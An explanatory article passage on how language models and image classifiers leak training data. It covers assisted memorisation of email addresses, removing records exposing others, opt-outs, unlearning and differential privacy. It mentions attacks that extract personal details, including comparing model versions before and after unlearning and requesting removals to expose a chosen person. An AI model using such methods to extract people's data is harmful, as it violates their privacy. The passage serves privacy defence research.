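All of Borkar and colleagues' experiments used fine-tuning and email addresses from one company's archive, and most used GPT-2 XL. Assisted memorisation also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B, and was less common in smaller versions of GPT-2, so it may not be limited to small models. Adding addresses increased leakage in Gemma 2B as well. The paper describes no removal rounds for Llama or Gemma, so the evidence that removal exposes other people is weaker than the evidence for the other two effects.

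The researchers also inserted addresses into every passage, making them far more frequent than in most web text. Pretraining data would contain much more unrelated text for each address, which reduced memorisation in the Hubble experiment. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text had little average effect on how well Pythia memorised rarely repeated passages. Assisted memorisation may therefore be uncommon in pretraining, although an average could hide larger effects on a few passages with unusually similar names.

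Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, applied the same remove-and-retrain method to pretraining to study a different question, whether models can still complete passages that were deleted from their training data. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch, deleted passages from the training data that the models could complete word for word, and trained new models on what remained. Checking whether the new models can complete passages that the original ones could not would be a good test of the onion effect in pretraining.

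### Detectors that miss some addresses

The results for adding and removing addresses are compatible because one concerns total leakage and the other concerns who is exposed. In the image experiment, total leakage fell even though the remaining pictures became easier to detect. In the email experiment, training on a random half of the addresses instead of all of them cut the number of leaks by 80%. Using less personal data therefore seems to reduce total leakage, but a few people may become more exposed.

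This suggests that an imperfect detector can help even the people it misses. If it removed 90% of the addresses in Borkar and colleagues' largest training set and missed the rest at random, the missed addresses would have accounted for about 28 of the 283 leaks before scrubbing. If each of those addresses became 7.5 times less likely to leak, only about 4 leaks would remain, a reduction of nearly 99%. This estimate assumes that the missed addresses are typical and that the 7.5-fold reduction, measured in a small, address-heavy collection, applies more widely, so the reduction in a web corpus could be very different.

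Real detectors do not miss personal details at random, so the details they miss may resemble one another. If many similar names remain in the text, they could make one another's addresses easier to extract, while people whose names the detector recognises get most of the protection. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with the addresses a real detector misses, rather than a random tenth.

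Masking email addresses but not names would also leave much of the overlapping text in place. Borkar and colleagues removed passages containing the names themselves, and cases of assisted memorisation fell from 177 to 10. Most open pipelines would leave those passages in the training data, so they may prevent fewer cases.

### Opt-outs and retraining

An opt-out usually removes a few people's details and leaves everyone else's. The people most likely to opt out may be those who have seen a model give out their details. Their requests would then resemble the experiments that removed the most exposed records, which made the next most exposed records easier to extract. If the secretary and captain of Tarnbeck Chess Club opt out, Ilona's address might become the model's most probable answer to a question about the club.

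A developer should test the addresses that remain as well as the ones it removed. Carlini and colleagues point out that a privacy test's result applies only to the exact dataset tested, so someone who appears safe today could become exposed after other people's data is removed. They also warn that an attacker could ask for certain records to be removed in order to expose a chosen person.

Removing one copy of a page may not protect even the person who opts out. In the pretraining experiment by Liu and colleagues, new models trained without exact copies of certain passages still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and shorter matching stretches remained in the training data, and some passages followed patterns that a model could continue without having seen the text. Stricter filters that also removed partial matches reduced that share to about 1%.

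Retraining a large model after every request would be very expensive, so developers may prefer unlearning on the finished model. Borkar and colleagues left open whether this would expose other people too. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) removed pictures from image classifiers with five methods, including full retraining. Each method made the remaining pictures easier to identify as training data. In one retraining test, an attack's success rate on these pictures rose from 80% to 91% or 93% (two of the paper's tables disagree). But this rate counts only training pictures, so it would also rise if the attack became more likely to flag any picture as training data.

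An attacker who can compare a model before and after unlearning may learn even more. Fu and colleagues identified remaining pictures more accurately this way, and *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also reports that such comparisons put retained data at risk. The attacker needs both versions, which are easy to get if the developer has published the weights of each.

Evidence from language models suggests the opposite. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 unlearning methods, mainly on personal details from the Enron emails. Unlearning some people's details also made the model less likely to produce other people's. The effect was stronger for details that pushed the model's weights in similar directions (a correlation of 0.73), but was unrelated to who had emailed whom (−0.04). A plausible reason for the difference is that unlearning pushes the weights away from the removed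 details, which weakens similar ones too, whereas retraining only leaves the removed details out.

However, this protection was often shallow. Most methods mainly changed the model's final layers, and fine-tuning could bring back much of the forgotten information. Chen and colleagues changed several layers at once, but fine-tuning still recovered about 30% of the details.

Differentially private training protects more dependably against these side effects, because its guarantee for each record holds whatever other records are in the data. When Fu and colleagues tested it on one small image classifier, an attack that sorted pictures into removed, retained and unseen performed at roughly chance level, but the classifier's accuracy on new pictures fell from 68% to 50%.
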